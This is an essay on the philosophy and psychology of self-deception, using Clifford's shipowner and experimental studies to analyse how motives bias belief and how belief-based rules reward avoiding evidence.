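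The values in the table are those of an owner who cares more about not *knowingly* drowning people than about whether they drown. Talbott's argument suits such an owner, and a rule that permits the voyage if he believes it harmless rewards his preference. If he instead cared about his passengers as much as the driver cares about his own life, a false belief that the ship was safe would be a disaster by his own standards, and he would want to know the truth.

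There is also a difficulty about the word "coherent". A coherent person cannot expect evidence to move his credence, on average, in the direction he likes. If the owner biases his thinking, his chance of feeling reassured is

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.72$$

The part of this in which the ship is safe is 0.36, or half. So if he knows that he has biased his thinking and then feels reassured, his credence that the ship is safe should be only 0.50, which is too low for belief. If he had thought honestly and felt reassured, it should have been 0.20 out of 0.26, or about 0.77. Biasing his thinking makes him more likely to feel reassured, but it also makes that feeling weaker evidence that the ship is safe.

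The plan therefore works only if the owner does not take the bias into account when he judges the result. Talbott makes a similar point when he says that self-deceivers have to bias their thinking about their own motives as well as about the original question. But the owner chose to bias his thinking because of what it would do to his beliefs. If he does not use that information when he weighs the evidence, either he has forgotten it, as the official did, or he still has it and used it only to make the choice.

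Talbott can say that this is an innocent division, one we need anyway to explain ordinary behaviour. That seems a fair defence of his view that no second agent is involved. But the owner is then not coherent in the full sense, which requires him to use everything he knows. And if he succeeds in deceiving himself, he has a high credence that the ship is safe and a low credence in harm, so he does not predict the harm he once feared.

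### A mind with several stores of belief

A person can have contradictory beliefs without wanting to. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. Once he noticed the inconsistency, he corrected it.

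Andy Egan argued in 2008 that keeping separate stores of beliefs can be a good way for a mind to work, even if it has plenty of time and memory. Suppose that some of a person's faculties, such as perception, produce beliefs automatically and are sometimes wrong. If she used a single store of beliefs for everything, each false belief could affect all her reasoning and actions. Separate stores make it easier to limit that effect.

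Psychologists have described mechanisms that might keep beliefs apart in this way. Stephanie Brown and Douglas Kenrick, replying to Mele, point out that people remember things better in the setting where they learned them, so someone might believe one thing in a doctor's surgery and its opposite in a pub. Mele finds their examples unconvincing. A person who thinks of alcohol as poisonous at the doctor's and delightful among friends does not contradict himself, because a poison can be pleasant. Someone who changes his mind about casual sex after a film about AIDS may have given up his earlier belief.

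A shipowner could be a clearer example. In his office, he has learned how often old ships sink, and he plans next year's accounts around the insurance payout. At the quay, he has heard about all the storms his ship has survived, and he tells passengers that she is safe and orders her to sail. He does not have to want either belief to hold both, because he never thinks about the accounts when he is at the quay.

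We could describe him as a single agent with contradictory beliefs, since each belief guides some of what he says and does. We could also say that he has no settled belief about the ship, because neither belief guides everything he says and does. On the second description, there is no contradiction in the man as a whole, just as there is none in a shipping firm whose chairman and surveyor disagree.

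The choice between these descriptions seems to depend on how easily the stores combine. If mentioning the insurance at the quay would make him reconsider, he is one agent who has failed to connect two beliefs. He should still want to correct this, because someone could sell him a bet on a safe voyage when he is at the quay and a bet on a wreck when he is in his office, and he would lose money whatever happened. If no reminder could make him connect the two beliefs, it is harder to treat them as beliefs of the same agent.

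In either case he uses only one store when he gives the order to sail. The credence in harm that he uses for that decision is low, and his expectation of a wreck guides a different decision. So he can believe the voyage harmless and predict harm at the same time, but he uses only the belief when deciding whether the ship should sail.

The separation can also serve a person's motives. If the owner has learned that thinking about insurance while he is at the quay spoils his mood, he may get into the habit of not thinking about it there. This would provide the division that Davidson's account requires, without a censor to maintain it.

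### Voices, cold water and a missing half of the world

In 1979, Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to find people who believe a claim and its denial at once. They counted a person as self-deceived only if the person held two contradictory beliefs at the same time and was unaware of one of them, and a motive determined which one. Their experiment relied on people's tendency to dislike recordings of their own voice. Participants listened to fragments of recorded speech and said whose voice they heard, while the researchers measured changes in the electrical properties of their skin, a sign of arousal. When participants failed to recognise their own voices, their skin often reacted as though they had. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the other.

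Mele doubts that a skin response shows belief. The body's threshold for reacting to a familiar voice might be lower than the threshold for recognising it, even unconsciously. Douglas and Gibbins got similar results with the voices of acquaintances, so the response might show only that the voice was familiar. Sackeim later accepted that the skin response does not clearly demonstrate a belief. In 1997 he and Gur complained that if only a person's own reports count as evidence of what he believes, nobody could test for beliefs that he is unaware of. Mele answered that he objected only to what they inferred from their physiological evidence, not to using such evidence in general. He seems right about this experiment, because there is no sign that the supposed hidden belief guided anything the participants chose to do.

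Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, studied deliberate behaviour instead. They asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in cold water until they could no longer stand it. They then told the students that an inborn heart condition, which shortens life, affects how well people tolerate cold after exercise. They told some that a bad heart increases tolerance and others that it decreases it. The students exercised and then repeated the test. A majority changed their tolerance in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, although how long they kept an arm in the water could not affect whether they had the condition. Most denied having tried to change their tolerance.

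Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance believed that they had not tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele thinks this unconscious belief is unnecessary, because the students' desire for a healthy heart and their belief that a change in tolerance would be a sign of one are enough to explain why they tried. He compares them to Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love but does not believe, at any level, that this is her reason.

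Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, object that the students produced the evidence as well as interpreting it favourably. To shift their tolerance, the students had to register both how long they would naturally have kept their arms in the water and how long they needed to. But a person can register something without believing it. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance by responding to the angle of her bicycle, but she may have no belief about that angle.

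Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain such behaviour by treating an action's total value as the value of its ordinary results plus the value of the good news it brings. Suppose that ten more seconds in the water cause a student 2 units of discomfort, that a healthy heart is worth 20 units to him, and that keeping his arm in raises his credence that he has one from 0.5 to 0.7. The good news is then worth 0.2 × 20, or 4 units, which is more than the discomfort, so he keeps his arm in. If he realised why he was doing it, the extra seconds would be weaker evidence about his heart and the good news would be worth less. In the model, however, even a person who fully understands this may go on acting the same way, possibly because giving up early would now look like especially bad news.

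Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people can deceive themselves like this only if the situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed. They tested the idea in four experiments in which participants tracked a dot. This explanation fits pain tolerance well, because Quattrone and Tversky noted that most people think they can't control it.

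Even if Quattrone and Tversky were right about the hidden belief, it would concern what the students were doing, not the consequences. A shipowner in the same state might not know that he was avoiding the surveyor, but that would not mean he expected a wreck.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a case that comes closer. After a stroke on the right side of his brain, a man seemed unaware of anything to his left. Researchers asked him whether a target was present on a display. When there was none, he answered slowly and hesitantly. When there was one on the left, he said there was none, but he answered as quickly as when he reported targets on the right. He had apparently detected the target and stopped searching because of it, even though he denied that it was there. However, he is only one patient, with a brain injury, and he may have detected the target without believing that it was there.

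## Self-deception without an intention to deceive, or without the belief

A shipowner can deceive himself without intending to. He may want his ship to be sound, read the surveyor's report with that wish in mind, and become convinced that the ship is sound while thinking he is only investigating. Some philosophers think that most self-deception happens this way. Others think that he never believes the ship is sound, but only says so, pretends that it is, or thinks he believes it.

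### Mele's six conditions

Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives six conditions that are together enough for self-deception. A shipowner who comes to believe that his ship is sound meets them if:

1. The belief is false.
2. His motives bias the way he treats evidence that bears, or seems to bear, on the question.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite belief more strongly.
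5. He consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the ship is unsound.
6. He reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly thinks that he is directing this reasoning properly.

The list includes no intention to deceive and no belief that the ship is unsound, so neither paradox of self-deception arises.

Mele includes the first condition because nobody is deceived in believing something true. Clifford's lucky owner, whose ship was sound, was not self-deceived in believing it was, however badly he reasoned. The third condition excludes beliefs produced by freak accidents. In *Self-Deception and the Selectivity Problem*, Jurjako (2013) imagines a mother who searches a crime scene for something to clear her son, slips on a wet floor and hits her head. The injury leaves her convinced that he is innocent. Her wish led to the belief, but not by biasing how she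 treated the evidence.

A wish can bias someone who has no plan to believe anything false. In Mele's examples, Sid hopes that Roz loves him, so when she turns down his invitations and mentions her boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Betty, who works for a politician, has heard that he is sexist and hopes that he is not. She searches his voting record and asks her colleagues in the campaign office, but overlooks better evidence that is easier to find. Mele thinks that a wish can make welcome evidence more vivid and so easier to remember. It can also affect which hypothesis a person tests, and confirmation bias then favours that hypothesis.

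### The error that would cost most

Mele explains how wishes have these effects using a theory by the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman, according to which people test hypotheses so as to avoid the errors that would be worst for them. People stop inquiring and believe a claim when they reach one level of confidence in it, and stop and reject it when they reach another. The more they would mind believing the claim falsely, the more confidence they need before they believe it. They can do this without working out which errors would be worst or how much confidence they need.

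The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with Josh, whose favourite chocolate may come from exploited farmers. No other chocolate gives him the same pleasure. If he wrongly believed that the farmers were exploited, he would give it up needlessly, while wrongly believing that they were not would do him little harm. He therefore needs much more evidence to believe that they were exploited than to believe that they were not.

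Suppose he starts with a credence of 0.50 that the chocolate is clean. He will believe it is clean once that credence reaches 0.60, but he will believe it is tainted only once his credence that it is tainted reaches 0.95. He reads reports about the producer, each of which shifts his credence slightly, until he reaches either threshold. His odds that the chocolate is clean start at 1. They are 1.5 at the threshold for believing it is clean (0.60 to 0.40) and about 0.053 at the threshold for believing it is tainted (0.05 to 0.95).

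Now suppose that the chocolate is in fact tainted, and that Josh reads every report correctly. Most of the reports will lower his odds, but the occasional misleading one raises them by more, and Bayes's rule implies that the average of his odds stays at 1. If q is his chance of ending up with the false belief that the chocolate is clean, then

$$1.5\,q + 0.053\,(1-q) = 1, \qquad q \approx 0.65$$

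Josh then takes a job with an organisation that campaigns for fair trade in chocolate. He wants the chocolate to be clean as much as before, but he would now lose his credibility if he were caught eating a tainted brand. Suppose that his limits change places, so that he needs a credence of 0.95 to believe that the chocolate is clean and only 0.60 to believe that it is tainted. The odds at the limits are now 19 and 0.667, which gives

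$$19\,q + 0.667\,(1-q) = 1, \qquad q \approx 0.02$$

His chance of falsely believing the chocolate is clean has fallen from about 65% to about 2%, although his wish and the available evidence have not changed.

However, different limits are not enough to meet Mele's conditions for self-deception. When Josh stops at 0.60, he has stopped early, but his evidence does favour clean chocolate, so he does not meet the fourth condition. Mele thinks the fear of a serious error also affects how people search for evidence and interpret it. Suppose that each favourable report should double Josh's odds that the chocolate is clean and each unfavourable one should halve them, and that he has one favourable report and two unfavourable ones. His odds should be one half, which is a credence of one third. If he persuades himself that both unfavourable reports are worthless, his odds are 2 and his credence is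 two thirds, which is above his limit of 0.60.

He then believes that buying the chocolate is harmless, and his credence in harm is one third. That is a significant chance, as the fifth condition requires, but he does not predict harm. So on Mele's account, the self-deceiver's belief and prediction agree with each other, but both conflict with his evidence.

### Why some wishes bias belief and others don't

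People want many things to be true without coming to believe them. José Luis Bermúdez calls this the *selectivity problem* and thinks we can solve it only by assuming that self-deceivers intend to acquire the belief.

Mele answers that how much evidence people need to believe something depends on how bad it would be for them to be wrong. In an example Jurjako discusses, someone accuses Gordon, a CIA agent, of treason. His parents and his colleagues all want him to be innocent, and they have the same evidence. His parents conclude that he is innocent, but his colleagues conclude that he is guilty because trusting a traitor could get them killed. Bermúdez replies that he would need little evidence to believe many claims and much evidence to reject them, yet he deceives himself about only a few.

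Jurjako argues that Bermúdez's own account faces the same problem. People often fail to do what they intend, so intending to believe something does not guarantee believing it. We would also need to know why a person formed this intention when others with the same wish did not. In *Self-deception and Selectivity*, Bermúdez (2017) answers that an intention can come from how a person sees his situation. For example, a husband ignores the signs that his wife is unfaithful because he sees believing in her as an act of loyalty, and he wants to be loyal.

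That plausibly explains where the intention comes from, but it also weakens the case for supposing there is one. If this husband differs from more suspicious ones because he sees trust as loyalty, that view could directly bias how he reads the evidence, without any intention. Neither side can predict who will deceive himself about what, so selectivity is a poor reason to prefer either. Jurjako later suggested that a full explanation might have to include a person's character as well as his desires and his style of reasoning.

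### Intending the steps but not the result

Lynch (2017) takes a middle position in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*. He thinks self-deceivers act intentionally but do not intend to deceive themselves.

His main evidence is a 1992 experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken. They gave women an article that linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, a breast condition. It described three studies that supported the link and one that did not, and the experimenters had planted flaws in all four. Some of the women drank two to seven cups of coffee a day and the others drank none. A memory test showed that the coffee drinkers had not avoided the unwelcome studies, but they listed more flaws in those studies than the other women did, and fewer in the reassuring one.

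Lynch infers that the coffee drinkers were searching for flaws in the unwelcome studies. People who search for something intend to find it, so these women were acting intentionally. They also checked the reassuring study less carefully, but they could have done that without intending to. Looking for mistakes in a report isn't suspicious, so a person can know that she is doing it and still trust the result.

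A shipowner like this might hire an engineer to look for errors in the surveyor's report but never think to have anyone check the captain's cheerful letter. He would come to believe the voyage harmless and would not predict a wreck. Although he thought all along that he was trying to find out the truth, he reached this belief through his own actions, so it is easier to hold him responsible than if his wish had caused the belief directly, as a drug might.

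Suppose someone offers the shipowner a pill that will make him feel certain that his ship is sound. If he intends to acquire the belief, as Bermúdez holds, he has a reason to take it. Lynch's owner wants the ship to *be* sound, and the pill would not make it so. To tell whether his bias comes from how he searches or from an automatic effect of his wish, we could ask him to search just as hard for flaws in the letter. If he tries and his judgment becomes fair, the one-sided search was responsible. If he remains biased, his wish is probably affecting what he notices and remembers in ways he does not control.

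Lynch also criticises the theory about costly errors. An engineer who wrongly refuses to believe that an aeroplane is fit to fly, because a crash would be so terrible, is overcautious but not self-deceived. In *The Pragmatic Hypothesis Testing Theory of Self-Deception and the Belief/Acceptance Distinction* (2022), Lynch argues that the theory probably describes what people accept for practical purposes, not what they believe. Mele counts distress as a cost of falsely believing bad news, but truly believing it is distressing too, so the distress is not a cost of *error*.

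His best objection is that false reassurance can be harmful too. A coffee drinker who dismisses a real warning may become ill, but the coffee drinkers were still inclined to dismiss it. The theory better explains Josh's case before he changes jobs, because if he is wrong about the chocolate, the farmers suffer and he does not. An insured shipowner is in much the same position. The theory therefore seems most convincing when other people would suffer from the mistake.

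### Someone who admits the bias

Richard Holton objects that a person could meet Mele's original four conditions, which did not include the last two on the list, without being wrong about herself. She might readily admit that she ignores certain facts because they would upset a belief she cherishes. Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived, because he thinks self-deceivers must be mistaken about themselves.

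Mele added his sixth condition partly in response to worries like this. He took it from Dion Scott-Kakures, who also used it to exclude animals. A hungry cat that mistakes a noise for the sound of food falling into her bowl may have a belief biased by her desire, but she hasn't reasoned about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordi Fernández thinks the new condition is too strict, since some self-deceivers never reflect on their reasons.

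An owner who says "I think the ship is sound, but I've avoided the surveyor because I want to think so" would pass Holton's test for self-knowledge. He would also have good reason to lower his confidence. If he doesn't, he is close to thinking that his evidence doesn't support his belief, and he can hardly claim he was unaware of the risk to his passengers.

### Behaviour that suggests knowledge

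The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. But she doesn't look at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to talk, and leaves unread an email headed "your class performance", which she dreads opening. Robert Audi and others think such tension is essential to self-deception and that Mele's original conditions leave it out.

Mele denies that psychological tension is essential to self-deception, but he added a fifth condition to his account to cover cases in which it occurs. He thinks a suspicion that the favoured belief is false is enough to explain the tension. Amélie Rorty describes Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters. She could do this without believing that she is dying, because a will is a sensible precaution if she thinks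 there is a 30% chance of it.

Lynch (2012), in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception*, supports this reply with the caffeine experiments. In Ziva Kunda's original 1987 study, participants rated how convinced they were of the link to disease on a six-point scale. Women who drank a lot of coffee averaged about 3, and everyone else about 3.5. In Liberman and Chaiken's version, the corresponding averages were 5.6 and 6.72 on a nine-point scale. The wish to be healthy made people somewhat less convinced of the link, but it did not make believers reject it. Lynch therefore proposes that self-deception requires only an unjustified degree of confidence, so a self-deceived person can still have nagging doubts. The experimental figures are averages, however, so a few of the women may have changed their minds completely.

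If Lynch is right, many self-deceivers have a middling credence. An owner whose evidence supports a 0.8 credence in harm might lower his own credence to 0.55. He would have deceived himself noticeably but would still predict a wreck, so he could not also coherently believe the voyage harmless. A rule against sailing when the chance of harm exceeds one in a hundred would still forbid the voyage.

Some behaviour is harder to explain by suspicion. In a case from Tamar Gendler that Lynch discusses, a man with a terminal diagnosis insists that he is well and argues against his doctors. But when he is offered a drug that would cure the disease but badly harm anyone who did not have it, he takes it. Lynch thinks that this man believed all along that he was ill, because what people do when a mistake would harm them is better evidence of their beliefs than what they say when a mistake would have no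 consequences.

### Saying it, pretending it, or believing that one believes it

According to Audi, a self-deceived shipowner unconsciously believes that his ship is unsafe but sincerely says that it is safe. He isn't lying, but he doesn't believe what he says. He predicts harm and only *avows* that the voyage is harmless. We would expect his avowal to affect what he says and little else, so he would reassure the passengers but not risk even a small sum of his own money on the voyage.

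Gendler thinks that self-deception is a kind of pretence. The owner imagines that his ship is safe so vividly that he feels calm and behaves accordingly in everyday matters, such as planning a party for the ship's return. But he is not trying to get at the truth, as a believer would be, and he drops the pretence when he would have to pay for being wrong. On this view too, he predicts harm and does not believe the voyage harmless. Planning the party would distinguish him from Audi's owner, and refusing to let his son sail would distinguish him from Mele's. (An owner with a one-third credence in harm might also keep his son ashore, so a better test would be an even-money bet on the ship's arrival, which only someone who thought a wreck more likely than not should refuse.)

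Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández think the owner is wrong about his own mind. On their view, he believes the ship is unsafe, but he also believes that he *believes* it is safe. The first belief is about the ship and the second is about himself, so they don't contradict each other. He can predict harm and sincerely report believing there will be none, and only the report is mistaken. Funkhouser's example is Nicole, who tells her friends and herself that her husband is faithful, yet keeps away from the places where she would find him with another woman.

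We could test for such a false belief by asking the owner what he would do if someone offered him that bet. If he has the false belief, he should confidently predict that he would take the bet, and then be puzzled when he refuses it. An owner who was pretending might make the same prediction, but he should not be willing to bet much on that prediction.

Van Leeuwen objects that, on these accounts, self-deception produces a state too weak to explain what people do. In his example, a businesswoman takes out a loan because she expects profits that her failing firm will never make. Such cases are convincing to the extent that the person would bear the loss. If she secured the loan on her house, that would be better evidence that she believes in the firm than if only her creditors stood to lose. Lynch gives a real case. In 2008 an Irish court convicted a woman of conspiring to have her wealthy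 partner and his two sons murdered. The partner defended her in court, visited her in prison, and paid private investigators a large sum to confirm her story that criminals had framed her. He is unlikely to have done this if he believed she was guilty.

Lynch argues that "self-deception" is the wrong word for knowing an unwelcome truth and avoiding thinking about it, because the person is not deceived and we already call this *escapism*. Gendler and Funkhouser do not deny that people also come to believe what they want to be true. It seems best to allow for both kinds of case, and to tell them apart by what the person does when a mistake would harm him.

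### Neither belief, or a belief that moves

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some people are *in between* believing something and not believing it. An owner might say that his ship is safe and feel at ease about it, but neither rely on it nor be surprised if it sank. There would then be no fact about whether he believed the voyage harmless, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, so he would not be a clear example of someone who believes an act harmless while predicting that it will do harm. The sign of in-between belief would be choices that vary even when the stakes and circumstances are the same. If he took every small bet on the ship and refused every large one, Gendler's account or ordinary doubt would explain his choices better.

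Chan and Rowbottom propose that a self-deceiver's credence fluctuates. In their example, a husband is confident that his wife is faithful until he comes across evidence that she is not. His confidence collapses, and his despair reminds him how much he wants her to be faithful. This turns his attention to signs of her love, and he ends up more confident than his evidence allows. At every moment his credences in her fidelity and her infidelity can add up to 1.

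On this view, an owner could predict a wreck on Monday, after the surveyor's letter arrives, and believe the voyage harmless by Wednesday, without ever holding both attitudes at once. To tell him from an in-between believer, we would have to check his words, feelings and bets repeatedly. They should agree each time and change together after good or bad news.

A belief-based rule would forbid this owner from sailing on Monday and permit it on Wednesday, even though he learned nothing in between. If he can choose when to consult the rule, he will tend to consult it when he feels better.

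### Experiments on motives and belief

*Temporal View of the Costs and Benefits of Self-Deception* (Chance, Norton, Gino and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on whether people who cheat come to believe in their inflated results. Some participants took a test with the answers printed on the page, and others took it without them. Those with the answers scored higher, which suggests that many of them looked. Everyone then predicted their score on a second test that had no answers. Those who had been given the answers on the first test predicted higher scores than the others.

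A person who scores nine out of ten with the answers in front of her, but would have scored five without them, should expect about five on the next test if it has no answers. Participants who had seen the answers did not make this correction, even when an inaccurate prediction cost them money, so they were probably not just boasting. Other participants, who only imagined taking the test, expected to cheat but did not foresee that cheating would raise their predictions. This is evidence against a conscious plan to deceive themselves, though it doesn't rule out an unconscious one. The inflated predictions could also arise without a motive, because people who have just read an answer easily feel that they already knew it. But predictions were more inflated when high scorers received a certificate, which suggests that motives played some part.

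In a follow-up, *The Slow Decay and Quick Revival of Self-Deception* (2015), the same team gave people several more tests without answers. Participants' predictions became realistic only after repeated evidence of their true ability, and rose again when they had another chance to cheat. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty that the journal retracted in 2021 because of fabricated data, so replications by other teams matter more than usual here.

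The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people may be prone to such mistakes because deceiving themselves helps them deceive others. A liar who knows the truth can give himself away through nervousness or the effort of keeping his story straight, a risk he avoids if he believes the story.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this idea in two experiments with 688 participants. Participants did a difficult mental task, and the experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done better than their rivals. Before these conversations, all participants privately estimated how well they had done. Those who had been told about the money were significantly more overconfident. The experimenters also gave participants feedback that was partly random, and those whose confidence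 it happened to raise were more persuasive afterwards.

Solda, Ke, Page and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Strategically Delusional*. Participants overestimated themselves more when they expected to persuade others. When they could seek information about their performance, they did so in ways that favoured good news.

In each of these experiments, a motive seems to have changed the estimate itself, as Mele and Lynch would expect. None of them shows that anyone believed one thing and predicted another. Audi could answer that even private estimates are only avowals, but that answer is less convincing when people lost money because of their estimates.

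Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested for the effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where teams are randomly assigned a side to argue. The debaters became more confident in their assigned side and shifted their beliefs about relevant facts towards it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. A lawyer who argues that her client's factory is harmless may at first merely accept the claim for her work. If she is like these debaters, she may come to expect less harm from the factory than she did before taking the case, without deciding to.

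## Avoiding evidence so that an action stays permitted

The coffee drinkers and the debaters let a motive affect how they judged the evidence in front of them. A shipowner can instead keep a convenient belief by making sure that nobody writes certain reports, while reading the others correctly and updating his credences as he should. His credences always obey the laws of probability, so he never believes the voyage harmless while predicting harm. It is less obvious why a sensible person would turn down evidence about his own ship, especially if it were free.

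### Why free evidence is usually worth having

In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good proved that a coherent agent never lowers the expected value of a decision by looking at free evidence first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose an agent can choose an act now or see the result of a test first. Let U(A | e) be the expected value of act A if the result is e. An agent that decides now has to choose one act for all the possible results, so the most it can expect is

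$$\max_A \sum_e P(e)\,U(A \mid e)$$

An agent that waits can choose the best act for each result, and it expects

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_A U(A \mid e)$$

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because the agent can still choose the act it would have chosen at the start, whatever the result. It is larger if some possible result would make a different act better.

For example, suppose an act is worth 10, harm would be a loss of 100, and the agent believes there is a 4% chance of harm. If it acts at once, it expects 10 − (0.04 × 100) = 6. If it first runs a perfect test, it will act only in the 96% of cases where the act is harmless, so it expects 0.96 × 10 = 9.6.

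The proof assumes that getting the evidence costs no money and causes no distress or delay. It also assumes that looking does not change the situation, as it would if the surveyor had to drill holes in a sound hull. Finally, the agent must expect to update correctly and then to choose the act that is best by its present values. Bénabou and Tirole's procrastinator does not meet this last condition, because he expects his later self to slack off if he learns that he lacks talent. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophical blog post, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents who learn things without becoming certain of them.

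### A rule that makes evidence costly

Now suppose that the agent must follow a belief-based rule with a limit of 5%. Its credence in harm is still 4%, so it may act without a test. If a test shows that the act is harmful, its credence rises to 1 and the rule forbids the act. Whether it wants the test depends on how much it minds the harm:

| | Expects if it acts untested | Expects if it takes a perfect test |
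|---|---|---|
| Agent that gives harm no weight | 10 | 9.6 |
| Agent that counts harm as a loss of 100 | 6 | 9.6 |

The first agent avoids the test, while the second wants it. The first correctly judges that there is a 4% chance that the test will make it give up an act worth 10, and it gains nothing in return.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent can choose from the same acts before and after the test. The philosopher Gregory Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians that apparent exceptions to the theorem always involve a hidden disadvantage to learning. Here the rule creates that disadvantage by removing an option when the test result is bad.

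Whether an agent wants the test depends on how much it minds the harm. If it counts the harm as a loss of h, acting untested is worth 10 − 0.04h, which is less than the 9.6 it expects from testing first only if h is more than 10. But an agent that minds the harm that much would not perform the act knowing it was harmful, even without the rule. So a free and perfect test is unwelcome only to an agent that would knowingly do the harm if the rule allowed it. Refusing such a test is therefore good evidence about what an agent values.

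The owner who minds *knowingly* drowning people more than he minds their deaths is no exception, because his preference works like a belief-based rule he has imposed on himself.

### Stopping at the right moment

The agent that gives harm no weight wants evidence when the rule forbids the act and avoids it when the rule permits the act. If its credence in harm were 6%, for example, the rule would forbid the act, and a perfect test would give the agent a 94% chance of permission. If the evidence comes in small pieces, the agent can therefore do best by collecting it until the act is permitted and then stopping.

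Suppose a shipowner has a 10% credence that his ship is unsound, in which case the voyage will do harm. A surveyor examines the hull plank by plank. One rotten plank would prove that the ship is unsound, while each good plank lowers the owner's credence slightly. The owner tells the surveyor to stop as soon as the credence falls to 5%.

A coherent agent's expected future credence equals its present one, and this is true whatever the agent's plan for stopping. The owner will end with a credence of either 0.05 or 1. If g is his chance of ending at 0.05 and so gaining permission, then

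$$0.05\,g + 1\,(1-g) = 0.10, \qquad g = \frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.947$$

He gains permission about 94.7% of the time, and in 5% of those cases the ship is unsound. The chance that he gains permission for an unsound ship is therefore 0.05 × 0.947, or about 0.047. His ship has a 0.10 chance of being unsound, so he gains permission in about 47% of the cases in which the voyage will do harm.

The results for 1,000 such ships are as follows, with a voyage worth 10 as before:

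| | Ships that sail | Unsound ships that sail | Average value if harm has no weight | Average value if harm is a loss of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspection stops at 5% | 947 | 47 | 9.47 | 4.74 |
| Full inspection | 900 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

After a full inspection, the owner is permitted to sail all of the sound ships and none of the unsound ones. Stopping the inspection early adds 47 ships to those the owner is permitted to sail, all of them unsound.

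His credence of 5% is still correct, because 47 of the 947 ships that sail are unsound. Anyone who started with the same credence and saw the same planks should agree with him, even if they knew why he stopped. By contrast, an owner who forgets half his letters without knowing it ends up with a credence that is too low.

The rule does some good. If the owner's credences are accurate, no more than 5% of the ships that sail can be unsound, no matter how he decides when to stop inspecting. Without the rule, an owner who gave harm no weight would send out all 1,000 ships, including the 100 unsound ones. A 1% limit would help more. He would gain permission for about 90.9% of all voyages, but for only about 9% of the harmful ones. With any limit above zero, though, he would still have a reason to stop before the inspection was complete.

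### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analyses the same problem with two people. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor and the judge both begin with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the kind of investigation but must report the result truthfully.

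If he holds an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The chance of an incriminating result is then

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

and half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty. That is just enough for the judge, so she convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

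The shipowner corresponds to the prosecutor, and the rule to the judge. His inspection clears every sound ship and 47% of the unsound ones, the most that the 5% limit allows. A single superficial survey that misses the fault in 47% of unsound ships would give the same result. *Whose Bias?* (2021) relies on a general mathematical result of this kind by Morris and Strack, that gathering evidence over time is equivalent to choosing a single investigation.

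The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. She decides correctly for 70% of defendants, the 30% who are guilty and the 40% who are innocent and cleared, but she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everybody. The same can happen to whoever sets the limit for the shipowner. Suppose harm is really a loss of 200, so that a voyage with a 5% chance of harm is worth nothing. Under a limit of 5%, which seems reasonable because it forbids every voyage that is worse than staying in port, the 900 good voyages are worth 9,000 and the 47 harmful ones lose almost exactly as much. A full inspection would have kept the whole 9,000.

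An agent that stops at the limit also has to avoid later evidence that would make the action impermissible. One worrying remark from a dock worker would put the owner back above 5%. In *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) treat a similar difficulty as a persuasion problem between a voter and her future self. They find that if she plans for the worst case, her best choice can be to learn something irrelevant to her aims, because this can make her future self harder to sway with further information. The owner could more simply stay away from the docks.

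### People who decline to find out

Experiments suggest that many people avoid evidence in much this way. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had participants divide money between themselves and a stranger. In the basic version, option A paid the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B paid each of them $5. 74% of the people given this choice chose B.

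In another version, the choosers still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but they did not know what the stranger would get. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. Choosers could find out by clicking a button, for free. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% did not click. When the two people's interests actually conflicted, only 37% chose B.

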